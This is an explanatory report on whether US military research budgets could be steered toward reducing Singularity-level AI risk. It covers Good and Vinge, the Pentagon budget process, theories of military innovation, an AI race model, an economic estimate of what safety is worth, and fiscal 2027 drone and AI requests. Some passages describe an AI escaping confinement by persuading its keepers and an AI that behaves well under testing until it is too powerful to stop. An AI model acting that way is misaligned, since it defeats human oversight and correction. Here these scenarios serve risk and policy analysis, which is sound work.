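# Military funding of transformative technology, and whether defence budgets can be steered toward Singularity-level risks

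## How defence research is funded, and what a Singularity-level risk is

Defence ministries have paid for much of the frontier technology of the past eighty years, including most of the early research on artificial intelligence (AI). The largest of these funders is the US Department of Defense, also called the Pentagon, which the administration has styled the Department of War since September 2025. It accounted for half of all federal research and development money in fiscal 2024, according to a *Defense Primer* (2026) on research from the Congressional Research Service, which provides nonpartisan analysis to Congress. Over the same decades, a few mathematicians and computer scientists have argued that machines will pass human intelligence and then improve faster than people can follow. If they are right, military planners have helped to pay for a danger as large as any they guard against.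 Whether those planners could be persuaded to fund work to reduce it depends partly on the strength of the argument and partly on how defence budgets are made.

### The idea of the Singularity

The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic form of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

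Most of the later worry about AI concerns that proviso, which Good discussed only briefly. In the chapter's first sentence, he claimed that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Much of the rest is about how the brain stores meaning and memories. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reproduces the note in which Good thanked a typist at "IDA", very probably the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon.

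Good's definition guarantees only the first step, a machine that is better than people at design. A runaway also requires each generation to improve on the last by enough, and quickly enough, that the gains do not dwindle as the remaining problems get harder.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, gave the event its lasting name. His bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first printed use of the idea to a January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), his address to a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, sets out the idea in full. It lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological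 improvement of the human brain. Vinge wrote that any of these would bring a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", which he called a singularity. He noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word in the 1950s, though apparently to refer to ordinary technical progress.

Vinge thought that governments could not stop the Singularity even if they all feared it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large military and economic advantage that banning it only ensures someone else develops it first. Competition would also undermine safety, in his view, because rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able than an unrestricted one, and competitors would prefer the dangerous version. He thought confinement would fail too, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers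 would eventually come up with helpful-sounding advice that set it free.

Vinge supported these claims with analogies but no model or data, and research might change how much ability a safe machine must give up. He wrote that people still set the initial conditions and that small early changes could matter, although it may be hard to tell which changes are the right ones. He suggested a list of research projects on joining human and machine intelligence, to run alongside AI research without taking anything away from it. He also described how he might be wrong. Hardware progress could level off because nobody managed to automate the design work, leaving very powerful computers but no runaway progress.

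Predictions of when machines will surpass human intelligence have a mixed record. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window with four years left.

The Singularity is the point at which machine intelligence improves so fast, or so far beyond ours, that what follows cannot be predicted from the past. Three related terms are narrower. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. The US government's 2026 term "Super Intelligence", capitalised, instead refers to AI in general. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot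 regain control.

A Singularity-level risk is the risk that AI at or above human level causes a civilisation-wide catastrophe or a permanent loss of human control. This does not require an intelligence explosion or a disobedient machine. An AGI that faithfully carried out one side's orders in a war could also cause the catastrophe. The definition excludes most of what armed forces ordinarily mean by AI safety, such as preventing a drone from mistaking a bus for a tank.

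### From a plan to an appropriation

Suppose that a Pentagon official wants one dollar for research on keeping very capable AI under human control. The dollar starts in a system called Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE), whose first version Robert McNamara introduced as defence secretary in 1961. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the system sets out its four phases:

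- **Planning.** The under secretary for policy leads work on the Defense Planning Guidance, which translates the national strategies into priorities and tells each part of the department where to invest and where to cut.
- **Programming.** Each military department and agency draws up a five-year funding plan. The Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation reviews these plans and updates the department-wide one, the Future Years Defense Program.
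- **Budgeting.** The comptroller examines the first year of the plan and sends the result to the White House budget office, usually in December. The President's request normally goes to Congress in February.
- **Execution.** The department spends what Congress has granted and compares the results with the aims.

The cycle typically begins more than two years before the year in which the money is spent. An idea that entered planning in the summer of 2026 would first receive money in October 2028, when fiscal 2029 begins, and only if it survived every review. Hale and Lord, who led a commission that Congress created to study the budget process, testified that it is not agile enough to adopt new technology in time. They added that defence laboratories no longer lead technological change as they did in the Cold War, so the Pentagon now plans years ahead around advances that come from commercial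 firms. In 2024 their commission proposed a three-phase replacement. The comptroller's page, the Department of War's *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform*, still presents the old system as the one to modernise.

The President requests a defence budget, but Congress provides the money, and it handles defence in two separate laws. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees write the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which authorises spending, sets policy and imposes restrictions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA states that the act does not provide budget authority, the legal power to commit funds, though it has been a fairly good guide to what Congress will later fund. That authority comes from an appropriations act, which the House and Senate Appropriations Committees write.

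The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on appropriations explains that members of Congress who do not sit on the appropriations committees may still ask them for funding levels, or for wording in the reports that accompany the bills and give agencies directions. A member worried about loss of control could therefore seek a clause in the NDAA, a sum in the appropriations act or a paragraph in a committee report. Only the appropriation would supply new money, and it would have to fit under a spending ceiling, so funding a new project usually means cutting another.

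Late budgets are another obstacle. When Congress misses the 1 October start of the fiscal year, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that funds the government at about the previous year's rate. The Pentagon cannot then begin a new programme unless Congress writes in an exception, so established research can continue but a first programme on loss of control would have to wait. The Pentagon has started 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 under a stopgap or a government shutdown, according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26* reports that on 5 December 2026 Representative Joe Courtney expected the fiscal 2027 stopgap to run into March.

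All of this describes discretionary funds, which Congress votes each year. The fiscal 2027 request also included $350 billion in mandatory funds, which depend on a separate law passed through a procedure called reconciliation. A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while ordinary bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote. The armed services committees handle the defence part in place of the appropriators, and the resulting law can be less specific about where the money goes. The Congressional Research Service points out that the 2025 reconciliation law came without the usual statement tying each provision to a budget line. It also lists AI among the priorities for which the Pentagon sought mandatory funds in 2027, so a good part of the AI request depended on a law that might never pass.

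By December, reconciliation looked unlikely to deliver the $1.5 trillion the administration wanted for defence. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, conceded this in Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*, but insisted that the administration would find other ways to reach the same total. The Senate Appropriations Committee had already moved nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into discretionary funding, according to *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its bill. The committee's stated reason, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, was that progress depends on steady yearly increases and that "one-time infusions of cash" will not deliver it alone. The same reasoning applies to safety research, which needs people who stay with a problem for years.

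### What counts as research, and who chooses it

The Pentagon pays for new technology through the research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) part of its budget. It sorts this funding into eight categories by type of work.

| Code | Category | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | Knowledge with no particular product in view |
| 6.2 | Applied research | Work towards a recognised military need |
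| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Building and trying out components and subsystems |
| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | Prototypes under realistic conditions |
| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | Engineering a system for production |
| 6.6 | RDT&E management support | Test ranges, laboratories' upkeep and administration |
| 6.7 | Operational system development | Upgrades to systems in service or cleared for full production |
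| 6.8 | Software and digital technology pilot programs | Buying and updating software under one heading |

The first three categories make up science and technology (S&T) funding, where a new line of research on controlling AI would normally begin. The Congressional Research Service counts $18.9 billion, or 13%, of the $141.2 billion in the main RDT&E accounts in fiscal 2025 as S&T. Upgrades under code 6.7 took $51.8 billion. Defence experts have long recommended giving S&T 3% of the department's whole budget, but in 2025 it got 2.5%. Most military research spending therefore goes to engineering on weapons that already exist or soon will, and a large rise in RDT&E may add very little to the kind of research Good's proviso calls for.

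Congress grants the money to organisations. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force each have an account, and a "defense-wide" account covers the central agencies. Each account is divided into program elements, which are coded budget lines that can be as narrow as one type of Navy squadron or as broad as Air Force long-range planning. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that there are thousands of program elements. An outsider who wants to know whether the Pentagon funds a topic has to find the right line first, and a small project inside a broad line may barely show up in the budget.

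The four services held about three-quarters of the main RDT&E money in 2025, so they choose most of the projects, and they choose them to suit their own missions. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) exists to correct for that. President Eisenhower created it as ARPA in February 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and Defence Secretary Neil McElroy wanted it to take on important work that fell outside every service's mission. Research on an AI danger that no service is responsible for is a fair example. DARPA has a budget of about $4.3 billion and runs some 250 programmes through roughly a hundred programme managers. These managers are technical specialists on limited terms who propose a problem, win their directors' approval and then pay universities and companies to work on it. Persuading one manager can be enough to start a research field, though the field can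 lose its sponsor when that manager leaves.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) follows the same model for the intelligence agencies. It began work in 2007 under the Director of National Intelligence, outside the Pentagon, and has research teams compete on a defined problem, judged by the same measures of success. The appropriations subcommittees that fund the armed forces also fund intelligence, so the same few legislators oversee both agencies' budgets.

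### What it means to steer a defence budget

Steering a defence budget means changing what it pays for. The cheapest option is planning and analysis, such as forecasts, war games, or a contingency plan for an AI system that people can no longer shut down. A senior official can often order this work using existing staff and study funds. Safety research, which pays scientists to find ways of testing, monitoring and controlling advanced AI, costs more. It needs science and technology funding, a place in a program element, and a manager or legislator who will defend it each year.

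The remaining kind attaches conditions to the purchase of capability. The department still buys AI but requires, for example, that a supplier pass certain tests before anyone uses the system. This may not need a budget line, since the conditions can go into contracts, department policy or the NDAA, and the size of the purchase gives them force.

A budget can change in one of these respects without changing in the others. The Pentagon could hold a yearly war game on loss of control of AI without ever funding an experiment. It could also double its spending on safety research while its spending on autonomous weapons grew tenfold. Congress could require a shutdown test for every AI system the services buy without adding money for research into whether such tests work on a system more intelligent than the people testing it.

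Several kinds of evidence bear on these changes, each with limits. Budget documents show what the department planned to buy but seldom why. Histories can explain why, but only for one technology at a time. Surveys of officials record opinions that may never affect a budget.

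## Why a defence ministry would or would not pay to reduce such a risk

An official who asks for money to study loss of control over AI is asking a defence ministry to take on a new problem on top of its existing ones. Political scientists have argued for forty years about when armed forces do that, but their theories concern new ways of fighting, so they apply to AI safety only by analogy. A model of an AI race and an economic estimate of what protection is worth deal with the danger itself, but neither includes a defence ministry.

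### When armed forces change

The political scientist Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), compared how Britain, France and Germany prepared for war between 1918 and 1939. He expected armed forces to stagnate when left alone, because officers rise by mastering the existing way of fighting and would rather avoid the uncertainty of a new doctrine. Change therefore needs outside pressure, which can come from defeat or from civilian leaders who intervene, often with help from what Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, calls "mavericks", creative insiders who will work with them. *Predicting Military Innovation*, a study by Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla (1999) of the research organisation RAND for the US Army, adds another condition from the same school of thought, which is "slack", or uncommitted resources.

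Peacetime makes the problem worse, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*. Armed forces go for years without a reliable test of what they can do, so a reformer can prove very little. A poor but familiar doctrine may look better than a good one introduced just before a war. Officers can also resist outsiders effectively because they have technical prestige and can keep their plans secret from politicians as well as enemies.

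Posen's account is discouraging for anyone worried about a Singularity-level risk. Armies learn from defeats because they usually survive them, but nobody could apply the lesson after a permanent loss of human control. A defence ministry might still pay to reduce the risk after a smaller accident that frightened people but allowed recovery, or if a president or Congress insisted before anything had gone wrong.

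Stephen Rosen disagreed in *Winning the Next War* (1991). He argued that failure is neither necessary nor sufficient for change, and that armed forces can reform themselves in peacetime. To do so, they need a group of respected senior officers with a new idea of how to win, who then open a path to promotion for younger officers who specialise in it. The blog post *Promoting Counterinsurgents* (Abu Muqawama, 2007) quotes Rosen on why promotion matters so much: "Control over the promotion of officers is the source of power in the military."

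This is slow, because the younger officers must first rise to senior posts. Rosen's successful American peacetime cases were amphibious warfare (1905–40), aircraft carriers (1918–43) and helicopter-borne troops (1944–65), so the quickest took 21 years. Change is faster in war because commanders can try an idea on the enemy at once and casualties open up senior posts, according to the summary of Rosen in Haelig's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* (2017). Neither reason applies to loss of control, which has no battlefield on which to practise. If very capable AI is only a few years away, a reform that depends on today's captains becoming generals will come too late.

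Suzanne Nielsen, an Army officer, gives an account closer to Rosen's in *An Army Transformed* (Strategic Studies Institute, 2010), a study of the US Army's recovery between Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Politicians set the budget and ended conscription, but generals worked out the new training, doctrine, personnel rules and equipment, and a single organisation, the Training and Doctrine Command, had enough authority to make them fit together. Nielsen calls this reform, meaning a new or better programme that corrects a known deficiency. Innovation in Rosen's sense goes further and changes how a main combat branch fights, or creates a new branch.

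Research on controlling AI looks more like reform. It does not require pilots to give up their aircraft, so officers should accept it more easily than those who had built their careers on battleships accepted the aircraft carrier. But no service is responsible for it, and promotion boards may not know how to assess a captain who has spent five years on it.

A third theory concerns how military innovations spread between countries. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that to adopt an innovation, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the organisational capacity to change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. The Pentagon seldom lacks the money for a research programme, so on this theory organisation is the likelier obstacle. War games and university grants disrupt almost nobody's routine, but a rule that a service must reject an AI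 system that fails a safety test would change how the service buys equipment and fights, so it should be harder to adopt.

Organisational capacity is hard to measure, however. In the case of suicide bombing, Horowitz used a terrorist group's age to indicate how flexible it was. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on international security, think the group's size would be a better guide. Capacity is even harder to measure in a ministry as large as the Pentagon. If analysts judge the ministry's capacity by whether it adopted an innovation, no case could disprove the theory.

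The evidence does not clearly favour any of the three. Isaacson and colleagues tested ideas from Posen's and Rosen's schools against the Israeli forces from 1948 to 1982, the North Vietnamese army from 1965 to 1970 and the Chaco War of 1932–35 between Bolivia and Paraguay. They found support for senior champions and for career paths open to reformers, but listed recent failure only as a possible factor. All three cases were successes, so the study cannot show whether armies that failed to innovate also had champions. Haelig cites a 1994 paper in which Bradd Hayes, a Navy captain, examined several cases and found that no one theory was dominant.

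All of these theories also focus mainly on the top of the organisation. Much of the newer research that Griffin surveys examines changes that began with troops in the field. Ukraine's use of small drones is a recent example. Greco (2025), in *Tactical Innovation in the Military*, traces it to individual units and civilian hobbyists who bought, built and modified whatever they could. Soldiers can adapt in this way when they see a drone keep failing. They have no such experience of an AI system that people cannot stop, so this kind of adaptation probably improves everyday reliability but little else.

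### A race in which safety costs speed

Vinge worried that competition would undermine safety. Twenty years later, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) put a similar worry into a short mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

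A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. Enmity ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the team minds losing to a rival. The team values a rival's success at 1 minus enmity, so at an enmity of 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability. Let *d* be the leader's advantage in capability, *e* the enmity and *s* the leader's safety level. The follower can concede or overtake:

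- If it concedes, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower's expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*).
- If it overtakes, it has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It then wins, and its expected payoff is just under *s* − *d*.

Overtaking is worthwhile when *s* − *d* > *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, capped at 1.

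With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. The follower gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 by conceding and slightly less than 0.1 by overtaking, so it concedes. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, the follower could overtake with a level just under 0.2 and get a payoff of just under 0.2, compared with 0.15 for conceding. The leader's payoff would then fall from 0.2 to about 0.1.

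Both teams would do far better if they could agree that the leader would take its time and build a completely safe AI. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.2 to 1 and the follower's from 0.1 to 0.5. But without some way to enforce the agreement, the follower would be tempted to break it.

In the paper's model, the risk of disaster is always lower when nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, than when each team knows only its own or everybody knows everything. Suppose that the two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and that chance gives each a capability between 0 and 0.5. The paper's formulas then put the risk at 50% if nobody knows any capability, 67% if everybody knows everything, and 78% if each team knows only its own. The order of the last two depends on enmity and on how much capability matters. The benefit of ignorance conflicts with the work of defence ministries' intelligence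 services, which exist partly to find out how far rivals have got.

The model leaves out a great deal. It assumes that all the teams feel equal enmity towards each other, that they choose their safety level once, and that there is exactly one winner. Nobody has measured enmity in a real race. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that real teams might have only vague information and that enmity might vary between pairs. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that developers may need a certain amount of safety for their AI to work in the real world at all, and that the model has no government regulator.

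Armed forces have their own reasons to want some kinds of safety, because a weapon that ignores its operator is a bad weapon. A large customer that refuses to buy unsafe systems can also do part of a regulator's job. This helps less against an AI system that behaves well in every test and becomes dangerous only when it is too powerful to stop, because the customer would see nothing wrong with it.

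The most important assumption for a research budget is that a team loses one unit of speed for each unit of safety it adds. Safety research might reduce that loss. If it halved the loss for both teams, the follower would have to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap. By the same algebra, the leader could then choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60% even though the teams disliked each other as much as before. Armstrong and colleagues similarly recommend steering research towards technical approaches that offer little reward for taking risks.

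### What protection is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value US agencies place on a life when they weigh up regulations, which is around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. Average output per person in the United States is about $85,000 a year, so the country should be willing to give up more than a year's income to remove a 1% risk that AI kills everyone. If the danger lies ten to twenty years ahead, that comes to between 5% and 10% of income each year.

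Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. His main calculation counts only people who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley, in a chapter on how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes, also think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more spending. They warn against relying on the interests of future generations, because that argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people living now, which a democratic government could not ask for.

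The $100,000 is the value of eliminating the whole risk, but a government can only buy research that may reduce it. In Jones's baseline case, half of the 1% risk cannot be removed, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones also gives a test for when to spend nothing. The test multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of the lives exposed to that risk, in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, even the first dollar is not worth spending. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is justified. If safety research were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the right budget would be zero, even though the danger would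 be just as large.

Nobody knows the first of those numbers. Jones therefore ran 10 million simulations, varying it from 0 to 0.99 and also varying the size of the risk and the value of life. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. The average depends heavily on the ranges he chose, so it is weak evidence for any particular budget. It is better evidence that the right level of spending could be very large, and that it would be worth paying to find out whether safety research works.

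Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That is about sixteen times the Pentagon's science and technology funding in fiscal 2025. A field with few trained researchers could hardly absorb that much money quickly, and the last billion dollars would probably achieve much less than the first.

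Reducing the risk can also be worth more to the country than to the ministry. Everyone would benefit from safer AI, including America's rivals, while the cost would fall on whichever service had to give up a ship or a squadron. Jones's calculation therefore gives a president or a legislator a much stronger reason to act than it gives an admiral with a fixed budget. The money could also come from outside the defence budget, and Jones suggests a tax on the graphics chips used for AI as one way to fund the research.

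### Would military attention help?

Armed forces have money, and they are used to spending it on preparing for things that may never happen. The MIT notes describe soldiers as professionally pessimistic because they expect trouble and plan for it. This habit is unusual in government and suits a danger that nobody has yet seen. A defence ministry can also fund research that has no commercial customer and make safety tests a condition of large contracts. Its secrecy could keep a dangerous method from people who would misuse it. The ministry might even bring competing teams into a joint project, which usually reduces the risk in the race model. The Manhattan Project is the usual example of what money, secrecy and authority can achieve together, although it produced a weapon, the atomic bomb.

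The case against military involvement begins with the purpose of armed forces. The MIT notes describe them as organisations that are built to destroy others like themselves, tend to prefer attack to defence and are tempted to strike first. Isaacson and colleagues, drawing on theories of international competition, give fear of other states as a powerful reason for a state to innovate. Unlike a hostile country, a computer program that escapes its makers' control is an unfamiliar kind of threat, with no army to count.

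An official who wants money for AI therefore has good reason to describe the problem as a race with China. This may well succeed, and the resulting budget may include some safety research. But it also raises enmity, which in the race model can cancel or outweigh the benefit of the funding. Suppose military funding doubles the leader's advantage from 0.1 to 0.2, while the rhetoric needed to obtain it doubles enmity from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety level is still 0.2, and the chance of disaster is still 80%. If the rival responds with its own programme and the lead shrinks back to 0.1, the safety level drops to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If the lead had stayed at 0.2 and enmity at 0.5, the safety level would have risen to 0.4.

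Secrecy has mixed effects too. When enmity is highest, teams in the model that hide their capabilities are at least as safe as teams that reveal them. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can undermine the trust the two teams need to reach an agreement that would benefit both. Classified safety research also does little for a rival's safety, and a disaster in a rival's programme would be a disaster for everyone. Publishing the research would help more people but might reveal how the leading systems work.

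Supporters of military programmes can reply that the race will go on regardless, so it is better for a careful country to lead it. Jones hears the same argument from AI companies and calls it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Each laboratory joins the race because it believes it is probably safer than the others, though at most one of them can be the safest. The argument is stronger for a country that really has a large lead and will use it to take precautions. The model assumes the leader will do this, but a general under pressure to put a new system into service may use the time for something else.

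Much of the disagreement is about what the money buys. Research that makes safety cheaper helps whoever uses it and gives rivals little reason to fear it. Buying more capable systems may extend a country's lead, but it also gives rivals a reason to catch up. A defence budget would probably fund both, and the small safety programme might make the large capability programme look responsible.

### Predictions to test

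Each theory leads to different expectations about budgets, contracts and past technologies.

| Theory | What the record should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Posen | Safety money follows an accident, a defeat or pressure from civilian leaders | The armed forces start and sustain the work without any such push |
| Rosen | Senior officers champion the work, and specialists in it win promotion over decades | Programmes last for years with no champion and no career path |
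| Horowitz | War games and research grants come well before strict conditions on purchases | Strict conditions arrive first, or as easily |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Precautions shrink as a rival catches up or hostility grows | Competitors keep their precautions when the race is close |

Jones's work is advice about what a country should do, so low spending would not refute it. Low spending could mean that planners think the risk is tiny, doubt the research would work, or don't count most of the benefit because it goes to people outside the ministry. The claim that military attention makes AI safer has to be tested differently, by looking at whether the money has gone mainly to controlling the technology or to getting it sooner, and at how rivals have reacted.

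A single case may fit more than one of these accounts. The US Army's recovery after Vietnam followed a failed war, as Posen would expect, and was largely the work of its own generals, as Rosen would expect. The models' results depend on quantities that nobody has measured, such as enmity and the effectiveness of safety research, so the models alone cannot show which of the predictions holds.

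## What the Pentagon's budget documents show it buying

The Pentagon's yearly budget request lists what the department wants and what it would cost, so it can help show whether military money goes mainly to controlling AI or to getting it sooner. Congress must still approve the money, and by 5 December 2026 it had enacted no full-year defence appropriation for fiscal 2027. The 2027 figures are therefore requests and proposals, and the latest enacted figures are for fiscal 2026.

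### The first autonomy total

The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget request was the first to give autonomy its own section, totaling $13.4 billion. DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* gives an official's breakdown: $9.4 billion (about 70%) for uncrewed aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater craft, $210 million for ground vehicles, and $1.2 billion for software that lets these machines work together. MeriTalk reports that the department earmarked only $200 million of the total for AI and automation.

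The $13.4 billion is also spread across budget lines that Congress decides on separately, so no enacted figure corresponds exactly to it. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) describes a word search of the supporting documents for terms such as "autonomous" and "remotely operated". Such a search can pick up a programme whose documents mention autonomy only in passing and miss one described in different words.

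Enacted totals exist for the larger accounts. The President signed the fiscal 2026 appropriations on 3 February 2026, four months into the fiscal year, according to OpenOMB's *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-wide*. The Department of Defense had requested $179.1 billion for RDT&E, including $37.1 billion in mandatory funds. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) lists a final total of $210.4 billion, which was higher because the department planned to put $65.5 billion from the 2025 reconciliation law into research that year. This extra money may help to explain why the department relied so heavily on reconciliation in its next request.

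### Taking the $1.5 trillion apart

The White House's *Rebuilding Our Military Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the fiscal 2027 total for national defence at $1.5 trillion, with $1.15 trillion in discretionary funds and $350 billion in mandatory funds. The Pentagon's share is $1.45 trillion, of which $1.1 trillion is discretionary. The other $50 billion is for defence work elsewhere in government, such as the Energy Department's work on nuclear weapons.

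The fiscal 2026 column below combines the discretionary money Congress enacted with the department's plan for spending the reconciliation money. The other columns show requests only.

| Billions of dollars | 2026, enacted and planned | 2027 discretionary request | 2027 mandatory request | 2027 total request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole department | 1,009.1 | 1,100.0 | 350.0 | 1,450.0 |
| All RDT&E | 210.4 | 218.8 | 124.9 | 343.7 |
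| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | 0.2 | 1.0 | 53.6 | 54.6 |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | No comparable total | 0 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Science and technology | 27.8 | No published split | No published split | 25.7 |

Most of the new money behind the 63% rise in RDT&E is for things other than research. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them, and $40.6 billion for a programme that strengthens defence suppliers. Together these two items account for three-quarters of the mandatory RDT&E request. More than half of the supplier money is for critical minerals.

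The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) quotes Jules Hurst, then the acting comptroller, as saying that the Pentagon asked for mandatory money because it suited one-time increases and gave the department more flexibility over when to commit the funds. One-time money makes more sense for a stock of missiles than for computers and software, which need electricity, staff and replacements every year.

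### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) in 2025 to succeed Replicator, a Biden-era effort to field thousands of cheap drones. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For 2027 the department requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, with over 98% of it as mandatory funding. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) says this appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

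Hurst called the group a "pathfinder" in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Its staff test companies' drones, along with the software that coordinates them, and the military services will then run many of the resulting programmes. The department divided the $53.6 billion mandatory part as follows:

- $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems for use in the air, on land, on the water and under it
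- $14.4 billion for defences against drones at more than 250 sites
- $13.5 billion for a supply network that can keep autonomous forces going under attack
- $4.5 billion for software and control systems that let machines operate together
- $4.3 billion for training, exercises and the people who will operate them

All of this sits in one RDT&E line, in the category for prototypes (code 6.4). Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters with Hurst, defended the choice by saying that drones change within weeks, so the department will keep buying improved versions rather than settle on one design. That is a reasonable way to buy drones, but it makes the research budget a poor guide to how much research the department does. Hurst said that the drone money was "all going into existing systems and technologies".

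The $4.5 billion for software includes tools that would help people direct machines, including mission control and "intent-based tasking", in which a commander sets a goal and the machines work out the steps. This is control in the ordinary military sense. Nothing in the published description concerns a system that resists correction or becomes too capable for its operators to supervise.

Published totals for drones range from $53.6 billion to $75 billion because they count different things. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $20.6 billion for counter-drone work, a total of $74.6 billion. Hurst divided the same total by source, with $53.6 billion from the mandatory drone request and $21 billion from other programmes. The briefing slides in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget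 Request* (2026) add $53.6 billion to $20.6 billion to get "over $74B", probably mixing the two breakdowns.

The department also wants a permanent Autonomous Warfare Command. Defense Daily reports that it has set milestones for opening the command under a four-star officer by October 2027, although support for it in the NDAA looks weak. The command could give drone specialists the senior posts and path to promotion that Rosen thought a military innovation needs, but officers who specialise in keeping advanced AI under control have no equivalent command.

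### A sovereign AI arsenal

The department put its request for AI, together with the joint command-and-control network that links sensors, commanders and weapons, at $58.5 billion. In the Overview Book the Department of War lists four parts of it:

- $46.0 billion for a "sovereign AI Arsenal" of computing infrastructure
- $6.8 billion to put AI into weapons, information systems and office work
- $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, which support joint command and control
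- $2.2 billion for AI research and development

These add up to $57.3 billion, which leaves $1.2 billion of the $58.5 billion unexplained. The same document lists autonomous systems separately, which suggests that the total does not include the drones.

The name "AI Arsenal" causes most of the confusion about the largest item. The Overview Book uses it for the whole $46.0 billion, but the Congressional Research Service and Edwards's *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (2026) use it for only $29.5 billion. In the mandatory line items, the $46.0 billion is made up of $29.5 billion for procurement under the Office of the Secretary, $4.2 billion for procurement under the Defense Information Systems Agency, and $12.3 billion for that agency's operations. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* notes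 that the $4.2 billion line had no money in fiscal 2025 or 2026 and no discretionary money in the 2027 request.

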